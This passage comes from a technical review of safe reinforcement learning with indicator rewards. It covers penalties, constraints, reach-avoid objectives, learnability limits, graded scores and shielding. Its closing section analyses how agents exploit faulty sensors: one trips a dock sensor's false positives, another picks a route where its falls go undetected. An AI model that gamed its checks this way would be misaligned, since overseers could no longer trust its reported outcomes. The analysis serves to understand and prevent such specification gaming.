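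Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one with probability 0.25. They averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. They also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, and the learned penalty was a good compromise. When they raised the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

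The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a series of goals, and any collision with a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The baselines were TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and two methods that limit collisions, with the limit set to 0. Over ten runs, all three earned high returns but kept colliding because they took short, risky routes. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned lower returns. Ordinary TRPO kept the fixed penalty of 1, so part of the drop in collisions may come just from the larger penalty.

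The method applies only when an unsafe state ends the run, and it treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby and suggest using fractions of the penalty for lesser harms.

### When the agent can avoid the event for certain

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties in discounted problems where each action's outcome is certain. Its "viability kernel" is the set of refuges, the states from which an agent can be sure of avoiding failure. An agent that leaves the refuges is sure to fail, and the paper assumes that it fails within T steps.

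A finite penalty is therefore enough. An agent that leaves incurs the penalty w within T steps, which lowers its discounted return by at least γ^T × w. Leaving is a mistake if this loss exceeds anything the agent could gain outside the refuges. Massiani and colleagues prove that above a finite threshold, every optimal policy stays in the refuges and earns as much task reward as any safe policy can. A larger penalty does no harm in theory, because an optimal agent that starts in a refuge never incurs it. They note that a very large penalty can make exploration and numerical computation harder in practice, so it is sensible to use the smallest one that works.

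The sufficient penalty grows exponentially with T. If the agent can earn 1 per step outside the refuges and nothing inside them, the formula gives the following penalties.

| Longest delay before failure (T) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82 | 24.5 |
| 100 steps | about 418,000 | 177 |

The guarantee covers only an agent that starts in a refuge. The start state of the running example is not a refuge, because both actions carry some risk. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a penalty of w, the corridor is worth 4 − 0.122w and the gamble −0.18w. Raising the penalty widens the corridor's advantage, so the agent never chooses the gamble, however large the penalty. At γ = 0.95, the agent gambles if the penalty is above 23.7, and at γ = 0.99, if it is above 6.5.

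When the event can be avoided with certainty, a designer can also make avoiding it a hard constraint. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) does this for aircraft that switch between an experimental controller and a trusted backup. The aim is to use the experimental controller as much as possible without ever entering an unsafe state. A common rule simulates the experimental controller a short time ahead and switches to the backup if the simulation becomes unsafe. Because an aircraft has inertia, the backup may then take over too late to prevent a crash, so the aircraft has to switch while the backup can still keep it safe.

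Miller and colleagues prove that if any safe policy exists, there is an optimal one that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They also build the constraint into a modified reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm can search for this policy. If the best policy under the modified reward has a value of at least 0, it is safe and optimal for the original problem.

A hard constraint to reach a target may leave no optimal policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it waits, earns nothing after it leaves for the target, and must eventually reach the target. With γ = 0.9, leaving after n steps is worth 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ). Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever breaks the constraint.

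### Limits on the probability of the event

Sometimes a designer can accept a certain amount of risk. Suppose that the probability of the event in the running example must not exceed 0.5. If the agent takes the corridor with probability q, the event has probability 0.2 + 0.8q and the expected task reward is 4q. The agent therefore chooses the largest q that the limit allows:

0.2 + 0.8q = 0.5, so q = 0.375

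Its expected task reward is 1.5. No penalty gives the agent a reason to choose this policy over all others. With a penalty of w, its return is

4q − w(0.2 + 0.8q) = (4 − 0.8w)q − 0.2w

Below 5, the optimal policy makes q as large as possible, and above 5 it makes q as small as possible. At exactly 5 the return is −1 for every q, so the corridor, the gamble and any mixture of the two are equally good.

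Massiani and colleagues give a similar example, in which the agent can stay safe for no reward or earn 1 by moving to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, an agent that makes this choice once should fail with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 makes this policy optimal, and under that penalty every other probability of failure is optimal too. Strong duality, a general theorem, guarantees that some penalty makes the best constrained policy optimal. Unsafe policies may also be optimal under that penalty, so an algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may return one of them. This problem does not arise when the permitted risk is zero and the agent starts in a refuge. The agent then faces an ordinary problem in which it never leaves the refuges, and it does not need to randomise.

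In the constrained problem, the penalty of 5 is the extra reward the agent can earn per unit increase in the allowed probability. For example, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 lets the agent raise q by 0.125 and earn another 0.5. A designer who finds this rate too low or too high can adjust the limit.

A limit also has disadvantages. If the designer sets it below 0.2, no policy satisfies it, whereas an agent given a penalty always has a policy it can follow. The agent also has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. Finally, the limit holds only on average, so the event is still certain in the three runs out of eight in which the agent takes the corridor.

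A designer might forbid randomising for that reason. The best policy under the limit can then be one that is not best under any penalty. Suppose the ledge gives a reward of 1 instead of 3 and the limit is 0.6. An agent that may not randomise takes the ledge, because the corridor is too risky and the gamble gives no reward. With a penalty w, the ledge is worth 1 − 0.6w, and at every w at least one of the other two options is worth more. An agent that may randomise can do better than the ledge by tossing a coin between the corridor and the gamble, which has the same risk of 0.6 and an expected reward of 2.

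### Strict priority for avoidance

Under strict priority, the agent considers the task reward only when choosing among the policies with the lowest probability of the event. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-stage method for such problems. The first stage computes the best probability of avoiding the event from each state and deletes every action that lowers it. The second searches the remaining model for a policy with the highest average reward per step over the runs that avoid the event.

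This works because the policies that always take value-preserving actions are exactly the safest ones, so the second stage can choose freely among them.

If the priority is to reach a target, deleting actions is not enough, because the remaining actions may let the agent wait forever. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore also change the transition probabilities. They multiply each one by the highest probability of reaching the target from the next state and divide it by the highest probability from the current state. In the altered model, policies that were optimal for reaching the target do so with certainty, and all others take infinite time on average. Minimising the average time then gives the policy that, among those most likely to reach the target, has the shortest average time over successful runs.

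In the altered version of the earlier "gamble" and "wait" example, gambling succeeds with probability 0.2 × 1/0.2 = 1, and waiting still leads back to the start. The shortest policy is to gamble immediately.

The two-stage method was tested on Frozen Lake, a grid in which a robot slides on ice and must reach a target without falling into a hole. In one grid, the verification tool Storm found a policy with the highest possible probability of success, but its successful runs averaged 345 steps. The two-stage method found an equally reliable policy that averaged 34 steps. On 100 random grids, Storm's policy took at least twice as long as the two-stage method's in nine out of ten, and at least 1,000 times as long in 23 of the 100.

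In the same grid, strict priority can cause long delays. The shortest path to the target has 10 moves, but one of them passes a hole that the robot might slide into. To avoid that risk, the robot repeatedly moves up and comes back until it happens to slide past the hole. An agent with strict priority accepts any delay or loss of reward for any reduction in risk. In the running example, it would gamble even if the corridor gave a reward of a million and the gamble reduced the probability of the event only from 1 to 0.999999.

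Strict priority for avoidance gives the same result as a penalty above the threshold, and the designer doesn't need to know the threshold. But the agent has to know which policies are exactly equally safe. If it works from estimated probabilities, an error in the tenth decimal place can change which policy it chooses. The designer can allow a small tolerance above the lowest probability of the avoided event, which turns the priority into a constraint on that probability.

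### Reaching a target before a forbidden set

The reach-avoid objective uses a single probability for both aims. Chatterjee and colleagues write O for the target and K for the permitted region, which includes the target. Everything outside K is forbidden. Let v(x) be the highest probability of reaching O before leaving K from state x. With finitely many states, their Bellman equation is

v(x) = 1_O(x) + 1_{K∖O}(x) × max over a of Σ_y p(y | x, a) × 1_K(y) × v(y)

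Here p(y | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to y. Each 1 with a subscript is the indicator function of the set named in the subscript.

- 1_O(x) gives the value 1 in the target, where the agent has already succeeded.
- 1_{K∖O}(x) is 1 in permitted states outside the target. It lets the agent's choice of action count only while the run is undecided. In the target it is 0, so the agent can't earn a second reward. In a forbidden state both this indicator and the first are 0, so the value is 0.
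- 1_K(y) removes next states that are forbidden. Any solution of the equation already has v(y) = 0 there, so this indicator makes no difference to the solution. In value iteration, it stops a bad initial guess for the forbidden states from affecting the first round.

If every run eventually reaches the target or leaves K, an agent that always picks an action attaining the maximum is optimal. It doesn't need to randomise or remember anything.

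Suppose a robot can either dash or creep to its dock. Dashing succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot down the stairs, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Creeping succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck in a closet forever, so it is worth 0.8 plus 0.2 times the value of the closet. The closet's value is 0, the least solution of its equation, because a robot there never reaches the dock. Creeping is therefore worth 0.8, and a reach-avoid agent dashes.

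Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the dock and a penalty of w on the stairs. Dashing is worth 0.9 − 0.1w and creeping is worth 0.8, so the robot creeps when w is above 1.

The penalty weight matters here only because a run can end in neither set. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if every run reaches one or the other, any weight of 0 or more gives the reach-avoid objective. The probability of the forbidden set is then 1 − P(target), so the expected return is

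P(target) − w(1 − P(target)) = (1 + w)P(target) − w

which rises with P(target) whatever w is.

A reach-avoid agent treats falling down the stairs and never reaching the dock as equally bad. It avoids the stairs only because a fall would stop it from docking. If the closet had a second door that led to the stairs, a robot inside would have no reason to avoid that door, since its chance of docking would be 0 either way.

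### Adding a limit on risk

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) combines the two goals by adding a probability constraint. The agent maximises the probability of reaching the target before the forbidden set, while keeping its probability of ever entering that set below a limit.

In one simulation, a ship heads for a port on a windy river. It must avoid the island in the middle and everything beyond the banks. It can also anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water, where it is safe but will never reach the port. The table gives the outcomes of the best policy for each of three required safety levels.

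| Required probability of staying safe | Reaches the port | Anchors forever | Enters a forbidden area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |

The first row is the pure reach-avoid solution, because that solution already meets the requirement. Under it, the ship never anchors but enters a forbidden area in a third of runs. From the first row to the second, the probability of arrival falls about 1.5 times as much as the risk does, and from the second to the third it falls about 3.2 times as much.

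The analysis by Omidi and colleagues assumes that the forbidden set is absorbing. They compare their formulation with an earlier one by Ávila and Junca, which limits the risk in the same way but counts a run as a success if it ever reaches the target, even after visiting the forbidden set. Suppose the forbidden set is a wet floor that a robot can cross. One route always reaches the dock but crosses the wet floor with probability 0.1. Another never crosses it and reaches the dock with probability 0.95. A risk limit of 0.1 allows both routes. The first route is better under the earlier formulation because its success probability is 1. The second is better under the reach-avoid objective because the first reaches the dock without touching the wet floor with probability only 0.9.

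If the wet floor is absorbing, a robot that touches it can't reach the dock afterwards, and the two formulations agree. If the robot's behaviour after a violation still matters, for example because it should get off the wet floor, a designer can get the reach-avoid objective by recording the violation in a memory variable instead of making the floor absorbing.

Omidi and colleagues make the target absorbing too. Their limit on risk therefore doesn't cover anything that happens after the agent reaches it, such as a robot leaving its dock and falling down the stairs.

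### When the best policy needs memory

In the running example, an agent with a limit of 0.5 randomises but doesn't need memory, because it visits the start state only once. An agent may need memory if it can return to the state where it makes its choice.

Omidi and colleagues show this with three states: a start, an absorbing target and an absorbing forbidden state. At the start, the agent can wait or try. If it tries, it stays at the start with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it moves to the forbidden state with probability β and to the target with probability 1 − β.

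Suppose β is 0.2 and the limit on the forbidden state is 0.1. Under a policy that depends only on the current state, the agent tries with the same probability on every visit. If that probability is above 0, the agent eventually leaves the start, however rarely it tries, and ends in the forbidden state with probability 0.2. This exceeds the limit, so the only allowed policy without memory is to wait forever, which never reaches the target.

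An agent with memory can toss a coin once, then try until it leaves the start if the coin lands heads, or wait forever if it lands tails. It reaches the forbidden state with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which meets the limit, and the target with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The agent has to remember the toss, because tossing again at every step would mean trying half the time.

The agent can use a clock instead of remembering the result of the coin flip. If it tries for exactly six steps and then stops, it ends in the forbidden state with probability 0.094 and reaches the target with probability 0.375. If it also tries on the seventh step with probability 0.59, these probabilities rise to about 0.1 and 0.4.

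Memory can raise the probability of reaching the target from 0 to nearly 1. If β is 0.01 and the limit is 0.0099, an agent that decides once whether to try, and tries with probability 0.99, reaches the target with probability 0.98, while a policy without memory can't reach it at all.

Omidi and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy is enough when the best policy is safer than the limit requires. In general, they solve a linear program and use its solution to build two memoryless policies. The agent follows the first, then switches permanently to the second at a random time, using one bit of memory to record whether it has switched. This policy is optimal as long as at least one policy meets the limit.

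On the river, the paper compared this method with a memoryless policy built from the same linear program, at 12 required levels of safety. The two performed equally well at some levels. The largest difference was at a required safety of 0.932, where the ship reached the port with probability 0.160 with memory and 0.138 without, a relative improvement of 16%. The paper does not prove that its memoryless policy is the best one for the river, so the advantage due to memory may be smaller.

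## How do agents learn from indicator rewards?

A learning agent doesn't initially know the transition probabilities, so it has to find a good policy by acting and observing rewards. A first-visit reward is sparse, meaning that it is 0 on every step of a run except at most one, so it gives the agent little information.

An attainment agent learns nothing from the reward until it first reaches the event, because every run before that returns 0, whether the robot almost reached the dock or went the wrong way. An avoidance agent learns only from its failures. A robot that stays in the middle of the room gets the same return as one that rolls along the top of the stairs without falling.

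This difference grows as the agents improve. An attainment agent gets more information because it succeeds more often, while an avoidance agent fails less often and so gets less information about the risk that remains.

### What runs without the event reveal

Suppose that each run brings about the event with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a value of p is compatible with such a record if this chance is at least 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the largest compatible value is about

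p = 3/n

A robot that has completed 1,000 runs without falling may still fall about once in 330 runs, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its risk after n runs without a fall is about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that its risk is below one in a million takes three million runs without a fall. If the robot falls once in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Comparing two safe policies is even harder. If one fails once in 1,000 runs and the other once in 2,000, the agent needs about 24,000 runs of each before the expected difference in failure rates is twice its standard error.

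If an attainment agent exploring at random reaches the target with probability p per run, its first success takes 1/p runs on average. After 3/p runs, there is still about a 5% chance that it has never succeeded.

### Where the estimates start

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. Designers often start all the estimates at 0.

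With a reward of +1 for reaching the target, the lowest possible return is 0. If the agent's value estimates start at 0, every update before the first success leaves them at 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. With a penalty of −1 for an event to avoid, 0 is instead the highest possible return, so every untried action looks safe and the agent keeps trying new actions until they turn out badly. This is an efficient way to explore when the penalty represents a minor setback, but not when it represents serious harm, such as a fall down the stairs.

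Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many steps Q-learning takes to reach a goal when each action's outcome is certain. If the estimates start at 0 and only the goal gives a reward, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, the number of steps grows no faster than the cube of the number of states, as long as no two actions in a state have the same effect.

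Suppose 20 cells lie in a row, with the target after the last one. The agent can move forward from any cell, and it can also return to the first cell from any later one. With the goal reward, the agent chooses at random until it first reaches the target, which takes about 1.57 million steps on average. It reaches the target for the first time within 609 steps with the step cost.

The bound of 609 has a short proof if the agent always takes the action with the lowest estimated distance, which is the negative of the action's estimate. Let the total be the sum of all the actions' estimated distances minus the lowest one in the agent's current cell. This total starts at 0 and rises by exactly 1 per step, because the agent replaces the lowest estimated distance in its cell with 1 plus the lowest in the next cell. An action's estimated distance never exceeds the smallest number of steps needed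 to reach the target when starting with that action. Those smallest numbers add up to 609 over all the actions, so the agent must reach the target within 609 steps.

Koenig and Simmons also found that changing the initial estimates can have the same benefit. If the goal reward is 1, the discount factor is below 1 and all estimates start at 1, each unsuccessful visit multiplies an estimate by the discount factor, which steers the agent towards actions it has tried less. Without discounting, the estimates would stay at 1 and wouldn't show which actions those are. The designer may prefer this method to a step cost, because a step cost changes the objective to minimising the time to the target.

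In the running example, initial estimates of 0 delay learning for both agents. The first run to the end of the corridor changes only the estimate for the last cell. Each later corridor run extends the change back by one cell, so the estimate for choosing the corridor at the start doesn't change until the twentieth.

- Once a gamble has ended in the event, an avoidance agent prefers the corridor, whose estimate is still 0. The event happens on every corridor run, but the agent needs 20 of them before it begins to lower that estimate.
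- Once a gamble has succeeded, an attainment agent that averages the results of its gambles has a positive estimate for gambling and an estimate of 0 for the corridor. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it gambles forever. If it breaks earlier ties by tossing a coin, this happens with probability 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or about 97%.

Occasional random actions would eventually correct the attainment agent's behavior. If it chose at random in 10% of its runs, it would enter the corridor in 5% of all runs and need 400 runs on average to complete 20 corridor runs. An algorithm that updates every estimate from the final return of the run would need only one corridor run.

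### Why no sample size is always enough

For discounted rewards, some learning algorithms have a guarantee called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a permitted probability of failure. Except with that probability, at most N of the policies the algorithm ever outputs are more than ε worse than the best one. The bound N may depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the objective's description, ε and the failure probability, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

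Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for avoidance. Their proof uses two environments that look the same for a very long time. In both, a robot starts in one room and can either stay there or move permanently to a second room. In one environment, the first room is safe, but each step in the second room has a tiny chance of causing the event. In the other, the first room is the dangerous one.

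In each environment, the best policy avoids the event with certainty, but no policy is nearly optimal in both. A policy with at least a 60% chance of staying in the first room forever is at least 60% likely to bring about the event if that room is the dangerous one. A policy less likely to stay does badly if the second room is dangerous.

Suppose someone claims that N is one million, with a 10% permitted probability of failure. Let the danger be one in 20 million per step, and let the robot learn for 2,000,001 steps, outputting a policy after each one. In either environment, there is at least a 90% chance that it sees nothing go wrong. The guarantee would then require two things of a robot that has only seen safe rooms:

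- with probability at least 0.8, at most a million of its policies are bad for the first environment
- with probability at least 0.8, at most a million are bad for the second.

The two can't both be true of the same sequence of policies, because each of the 2,000,001 policies is bad for at least one environment. Two events that can't happen together can't each have probability 0.8, so the claim is false. For any larger N, a smaller danger gives the same contradiction.

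The rule of 3/n gives the intuition. No matter how many safe steps the robot has observed, the data are still compatible with some positive risk per step. If the robot stays forever, any fixed positive risk per step makes the event certain.

Alur and colleagues note that a modified proof covers attainment. For example, suppose the robot can choose between two one-way doors. Behind one, each step has a one-in-20-million chance of reaching the dock, and behind the other there is no dock. The robot would eventually reach the dock if it chose the first door, but in its first two million steps it will probably see no difference between them. Alur and colleagues also conclude that limit-average rewards have no such guarantee, because these rewards can express avoidance exactly.

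Yang's doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (2025), places these results in a general theory. Among objectives written in linear temporal logic, only the finitary ones have a PAC guarantee. An objective is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which we can always tell whether a run has met it. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" is finitary, but "reach the dock eventually" is not, because a robot that has not docked after a million steps may still do so.

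Yang also proves that an objective has a guarantee if it is computable and continuous. Roughly, an objective is continuous if any two runs that share a long enough beginning get almost the same score. A discounted first-visit reward is continuous. For example, at γ = 0.9, two runs that are identical for the first 100 steps differ in return by less than 0.00003. The undiscounted indicator is not continuous, because two runs can be identical for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

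A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to change the objective or know more about the environment. With a deadline of 100 steps, the dangerous room raises the probability of the event by at most 0.000005, so the robot can ignore it. Discounting also makes the distant danger unimportant.

Alur and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that restore a guarantee without a deadline or discounting. The first is a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. If the designer knows that no such probability is below 0.001, then 3,000 safe steps in a room are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the room is safe. The amount of data needed depends on this limit. The second is a list of the possible transitions, even without their probabilities. In the two-room example, the list would show which room is dangerous before the robot took a step.

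Yang's view that an objective without a PAC guarantee is effectively intractable for reinforcement learning seems too strong as a forecast of what happens in practice. The theorem shows that no sample size works for every environment, and its proof uses environments designed to hide the one fact that matters. Alur and colleagues point out that existing algorithms often work well and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. A learner can also approach optimal behaviour in the limit, as Le and colleagues showed, although it can't determine how close it is.

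### Scoring near misses

A designer can make the reward less sparse by measuring how close the agent came to the event. Hamilton-Jacobi methods from control theory do this by giving each state a graded score. The value of a run is its highest or lowest score, rather than the sum of its scores.

For avoidance, let q(s) be the distance from state s to the danger, positive outside it and zero or negative inside. A run's score is the lowest value of q it reaches. For attainment, let r(s) be positive inside the target and the negative of the distance to the target elsewhere. A run's score is the highest value of r it reaches. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) explain in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* that the sign of the score indicates whether the agent met the objective, and its size indicates by how much.

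Suppose a robot is 3, 1 and 2 metres from the stairs at successive steps of one run, and 3, 0.2 and 4 metres away in another. The runs are scored by their smallest distances, 1 and 0.2, so the robot learns that the first run was safer, although it fell in neither. Adding up the distances would give 6 and 7.2 and rank the more dangerous run higher. Similarly, an attainment agent that has never docked can learn that a run that came within 2 metres of the dock was better than one that stayed 5 metres away. However, the closer position may be useless if a wall blocks the way, so the distances can also mislead an agent during training.

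When each action's outcome is certain, the best avoidance score satisfies

V(s) = min{ q(s), max over a of V(next state) }

and the best score for reaching a target without touching the danger first satisfies

V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(next state) } }

The inner maximum in the second equation lets the agent either count its current position as its best approach or continue. The outer minimum caps the score at the agent's safety margin in the current state. These equations can have several solutions, so learning algorithms use discounted versions, in which V(s) is 1 − γ times the current score plus γ times the right-hand side. The discounted values converge to the correct values as γ approaches 1.

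A reach-avoid objective does not penalize an agent for entering danger after it reaches the target. In *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) extend the method to an agent that must reach a target and avoid danger both before and after reaching it. They first compute the best avoidance score from each state. They then replace the target score r(s) with the smaller of r(s) and that avoidance score, and solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem. A state then counts as a target only if the agent can stay safe from there on. In one of their tasks, a simulated F16 must fly into a designated airspace and not crash afterwards.

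Their algorithm came first or second against ten others in every task, on simulated walking robots, the F16 and a navigation task. Most of the other methods often reached the target or stayed safe, but few did both on the harder tasks.

The equations are exact only when outcomes are certain. Suppose an agent's best score so far is 0.5, and a coin toss will lead it to a state that scores either 1 or 0. Its highest score will then be either 1 or 0.5, which averages to 0.75. But an equation that takes the larger of the current score and the average score that follows gives max{0.5, 0.5} = 0.5. Sharpless and colleagues used an approximation of this kind and tested it by adding random disturbances to a simulated two-legged runner. In the task of reaching a target while staying safe, with noise up to a moderate level, their method's best success rate was 8 to 22% above the runner-up's. At the highest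 noise level, all the methods did equally badly. The comparison used the best learning curve from three training runs, so it shows little about how reliable the training is.

Averaging graded scores also changes the objective. Suppose one action always reaches the target with a score of 0.05, and another reaches it with probability 0.2 for a score of 1 and otherwise misses narrowly for a score of −0.1. The averages are 0.05 and 0.12, so an agent that maximises the average score takes the second action, which usually fails. If every success scored 1 and every failure −1, the average would be 2P − 1, where P is the probability of success, and the agent would choose correctly, but the signal would be sparse again.

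In a later paper, *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues mostly use two-valued scores and get additional learning signal by dividing the task into parts. An agent that has to visit a series of targets in order learns a separate value for each stage, so it can practise the last stage before it can complete the earlier ones. In simulation it reliably visited up to 128 targets in a fixed order while avoiding buildings. The team also used the method on real drones and a four-legged robot, which learned to herd three other drones through a gap. If the targets can be visited in any order, the number of values grows exponentially, with 1,023 for ten targets. The team warns that graded scores can lead to unintended behaviour, such as moving far from danger after reaching the target just to increase the safety margin.

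Another way to deal with uncertainty is to assume that an adversary chooses the disturbances. Hirsch and colleagues prove that two of the decompositions remain exact in this case, including the one for reaching a target and staying safe afterwards. The one for reaching two targets in either order fails, because the adversary may be able to dictate the order but not prevent the agent from reaching both. An agent that had to choose the order in advance would then appear unable to do the task.

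The adversarial approach ignores how likely each outcome is. If an adversary chose the result of the gamble in the running example, the gamble and the corridor would both lead to the event. An avoidance agent would then have no reason to prefer the gamble, although the gamble's actual risk is 0.2 rather than 1.

### Graded scores with probabilities

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use a graded score while keeping a connection to the probability of success. Their agent has to minimise a running cost, such as the energy it uses, while reaching a target safely with at least a given probability. For a fixed policy, they use the equation

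V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ × (average V one step ahead) } }

Lower values are better here. For a fixed positive number M, the function g is −M in the target and positive elsewhere, where it can vary with distance from the target. The function h is M in the unsafe set and −M everywhere else. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever V is negative, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least −V/M.

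As usual, discounting lowers this bound more when the target takes longer to reach. If the event in the running example is the target and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.122 for the corridor and 0.18 for the gamble. Pan and colleagues correct the bound by dividing it by the average of γ^τ over successful runs, which is 0.122 for the corridor and 0.9 for the gamble. This gives the true probabilities, 1 and 0.2.

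In general, the corrected figure is only an estimate and no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The agent also has to learn the correction from successful runs, so it still needs them.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the graded function helps by comparing their equation with an indicator-based, discounted version of the reach-avoid equation. Both methods used the correction and the same number of training iterations.

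| Task | Target reached with indicators | Target reached with graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, with noise | 44% | 80% |
| One-legged hopper, with noise | 32% | 94% |
| Navigation to a point | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

The results show that graded scores speed up learning, but not that indicators would fail with more training.

The required probability of success also affects what the agent learns. When Pan and colleagues set it to 0 for the hopper, the robot barely moved, which kept its costs low. Requirements from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, costs rose sharply for little further gain.

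### Limiting risk during training

With a graded score, an avoidance agent may need fewer failures to learn, but the score doesn't prevent failures during training. A shield limits these failures by restricting which actions the agent may take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) constructs a shield that keeps the probability of the event at or below a chosen limit in every run, including the first.

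The designer needs to know the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the task rewards. The method works in three steps.

1. The designer computes the lowest possible probability of the event from each state, using an algorithm that gives an upper bound, such as interval iteration. A lower bound would be useless here, because the shield might then allow too much risk.
2. The agent starts each run with a risk budget equal to the limit. At each step it chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and a budget for each possible next state. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current one, and no state's budget may be below its lowest possible probability of the event.
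3. Any standard learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the task reward within these rules.

As in Li and colleagues' lemma, the event's probability stays within the limit because the budget is 1 in the event states and never rises on average.

Suppose the limit in the running example is 0.5. A corridor cell needs a budget of 1, because the event is certain from there, and the gamble needs an average budget of 0.2. The agent may therefore take the corridor with probability at most 0.375. This is the same probability as in the constrained optimum, but now the restriction applies while the agent is still learning.

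The agent can also save its risk budget for states where taking a risk earns more reward. Suppose a robot has a budget of 0.1 and is about to enter either the hall or the landing, each with probability 0.5. If the robot can stay safe in the hall, it can assign the hall a budget of 0 and the landing a budget of 0.2. From the landing, it may then take a shortcut past the stairs that earns more reward but has a 0.2 risk of a fall. Because the agent can divide its budget freely, the best policy under the shield earns nearly as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit, provided that the bounds from the first step are tight. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an earlier form of probabilistic shielding had no formal guarantee and could exceed the permitted risk in practice.

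The limit applies to each run, so the expected number of events grows with the number of training runs. With a limit of 0.01, an agent that trains for 10,000 runs may cause the event 100 times on average. If even one event is unacceptable, the designer needs a limit of 0, which is possible only if the agent starts in a refuge.

Shielding is consistent with the result that avoidance has no general sample-size guarantee, because shielding assumes the knowledge that the learner in that proof lacks. If the designer's model leaves out the one-in-20-million danger in one of the rooms, the shield may let the robot stay there forever, in which case the event will eventually happen.

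The same method would not work for reaching a target. A designer could require that the highest possible probability of reaching the target never falls, on average, below a given level. But an agent can satisfy that rule by waiting forever in a state from which it could reach the target.

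## What happens when the indicator does not match the event the designer meant?

In practice, a reward depends on a test for the event, such as a pressure sensor at the charging dock or a program that checks an answer. A proxy indicator is 1 if the test is satisfied and 0 otherwise. It gives a false positive when the test is satisfied but the event did not happen, and a false negative when the event happened but the test is not satisfied.

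### Which errors does each agent exploit?

For any policy,

P(test satisfied) = P(event) + P(false positive) − P(false negative)

An attainment agent maximises this sum. It can increase the sum by making the event more likely, but also by making false positives more likely or false negatives less likely. An avoidance agent minimises the sum, so it gains from false negatives and loses from false positives.

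Suppose the event in the running example is docking, which the designer wants to happen. The dock sensor misses one arrival in ten and always fires by mistake in the safe state. The corridor then satisfies the test with probability 0.9 and the gamble with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.98, so the agent gambles.

Now suppose the event is a fall that the designer wants to prevent. The fall detector catches every fall after the gamble but misses nine in ten of those at the end of the corridor, where the robot lands softly. The detector goes off with probability 0.1 if the agent takes the corridor and 0.2 if it takes the gamble, so the agent takes the corridor.

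| Designer's aim | Test satisfied after the gamble | Test satisfied after the corridor | Agent's choice | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attain | 0.98 | 0.9 | Gamble | 0.2 |
| Avoid | 0.2 | 0.1 | Corridor | 1 |

Both agents make the worse of the two choices.

The equation also limits how misleading a test can be. Under any one policy, the probability that the test is satisfied and the probability of the event differ by at most the probability that test and event disagree:

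|P(test satisfied) − P(event)| ≤ P(false positive) + P(false negative)

A test that is wrong in 1% of runs can therefore misstate the probability of the event by at most one percentage point, provided these are runs of the policy that the agent actually follows. Suppose an engineer checks the fall detector on the logs of an old robot that took the corridor in 1% of its runs. The detector was wrong in 0.9% of all runs, and every error happened in the corridor. An agent trained with this same detector always takes the corridor, which raises the error rate a hundredfold, to 90% of runs.

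The error rate can't rise that much if the new policy stays close to the old one. If the new policy makes no trajectory more than k times as likely as before, the error rate grows by at most a factor of k. In the example, k is 100.

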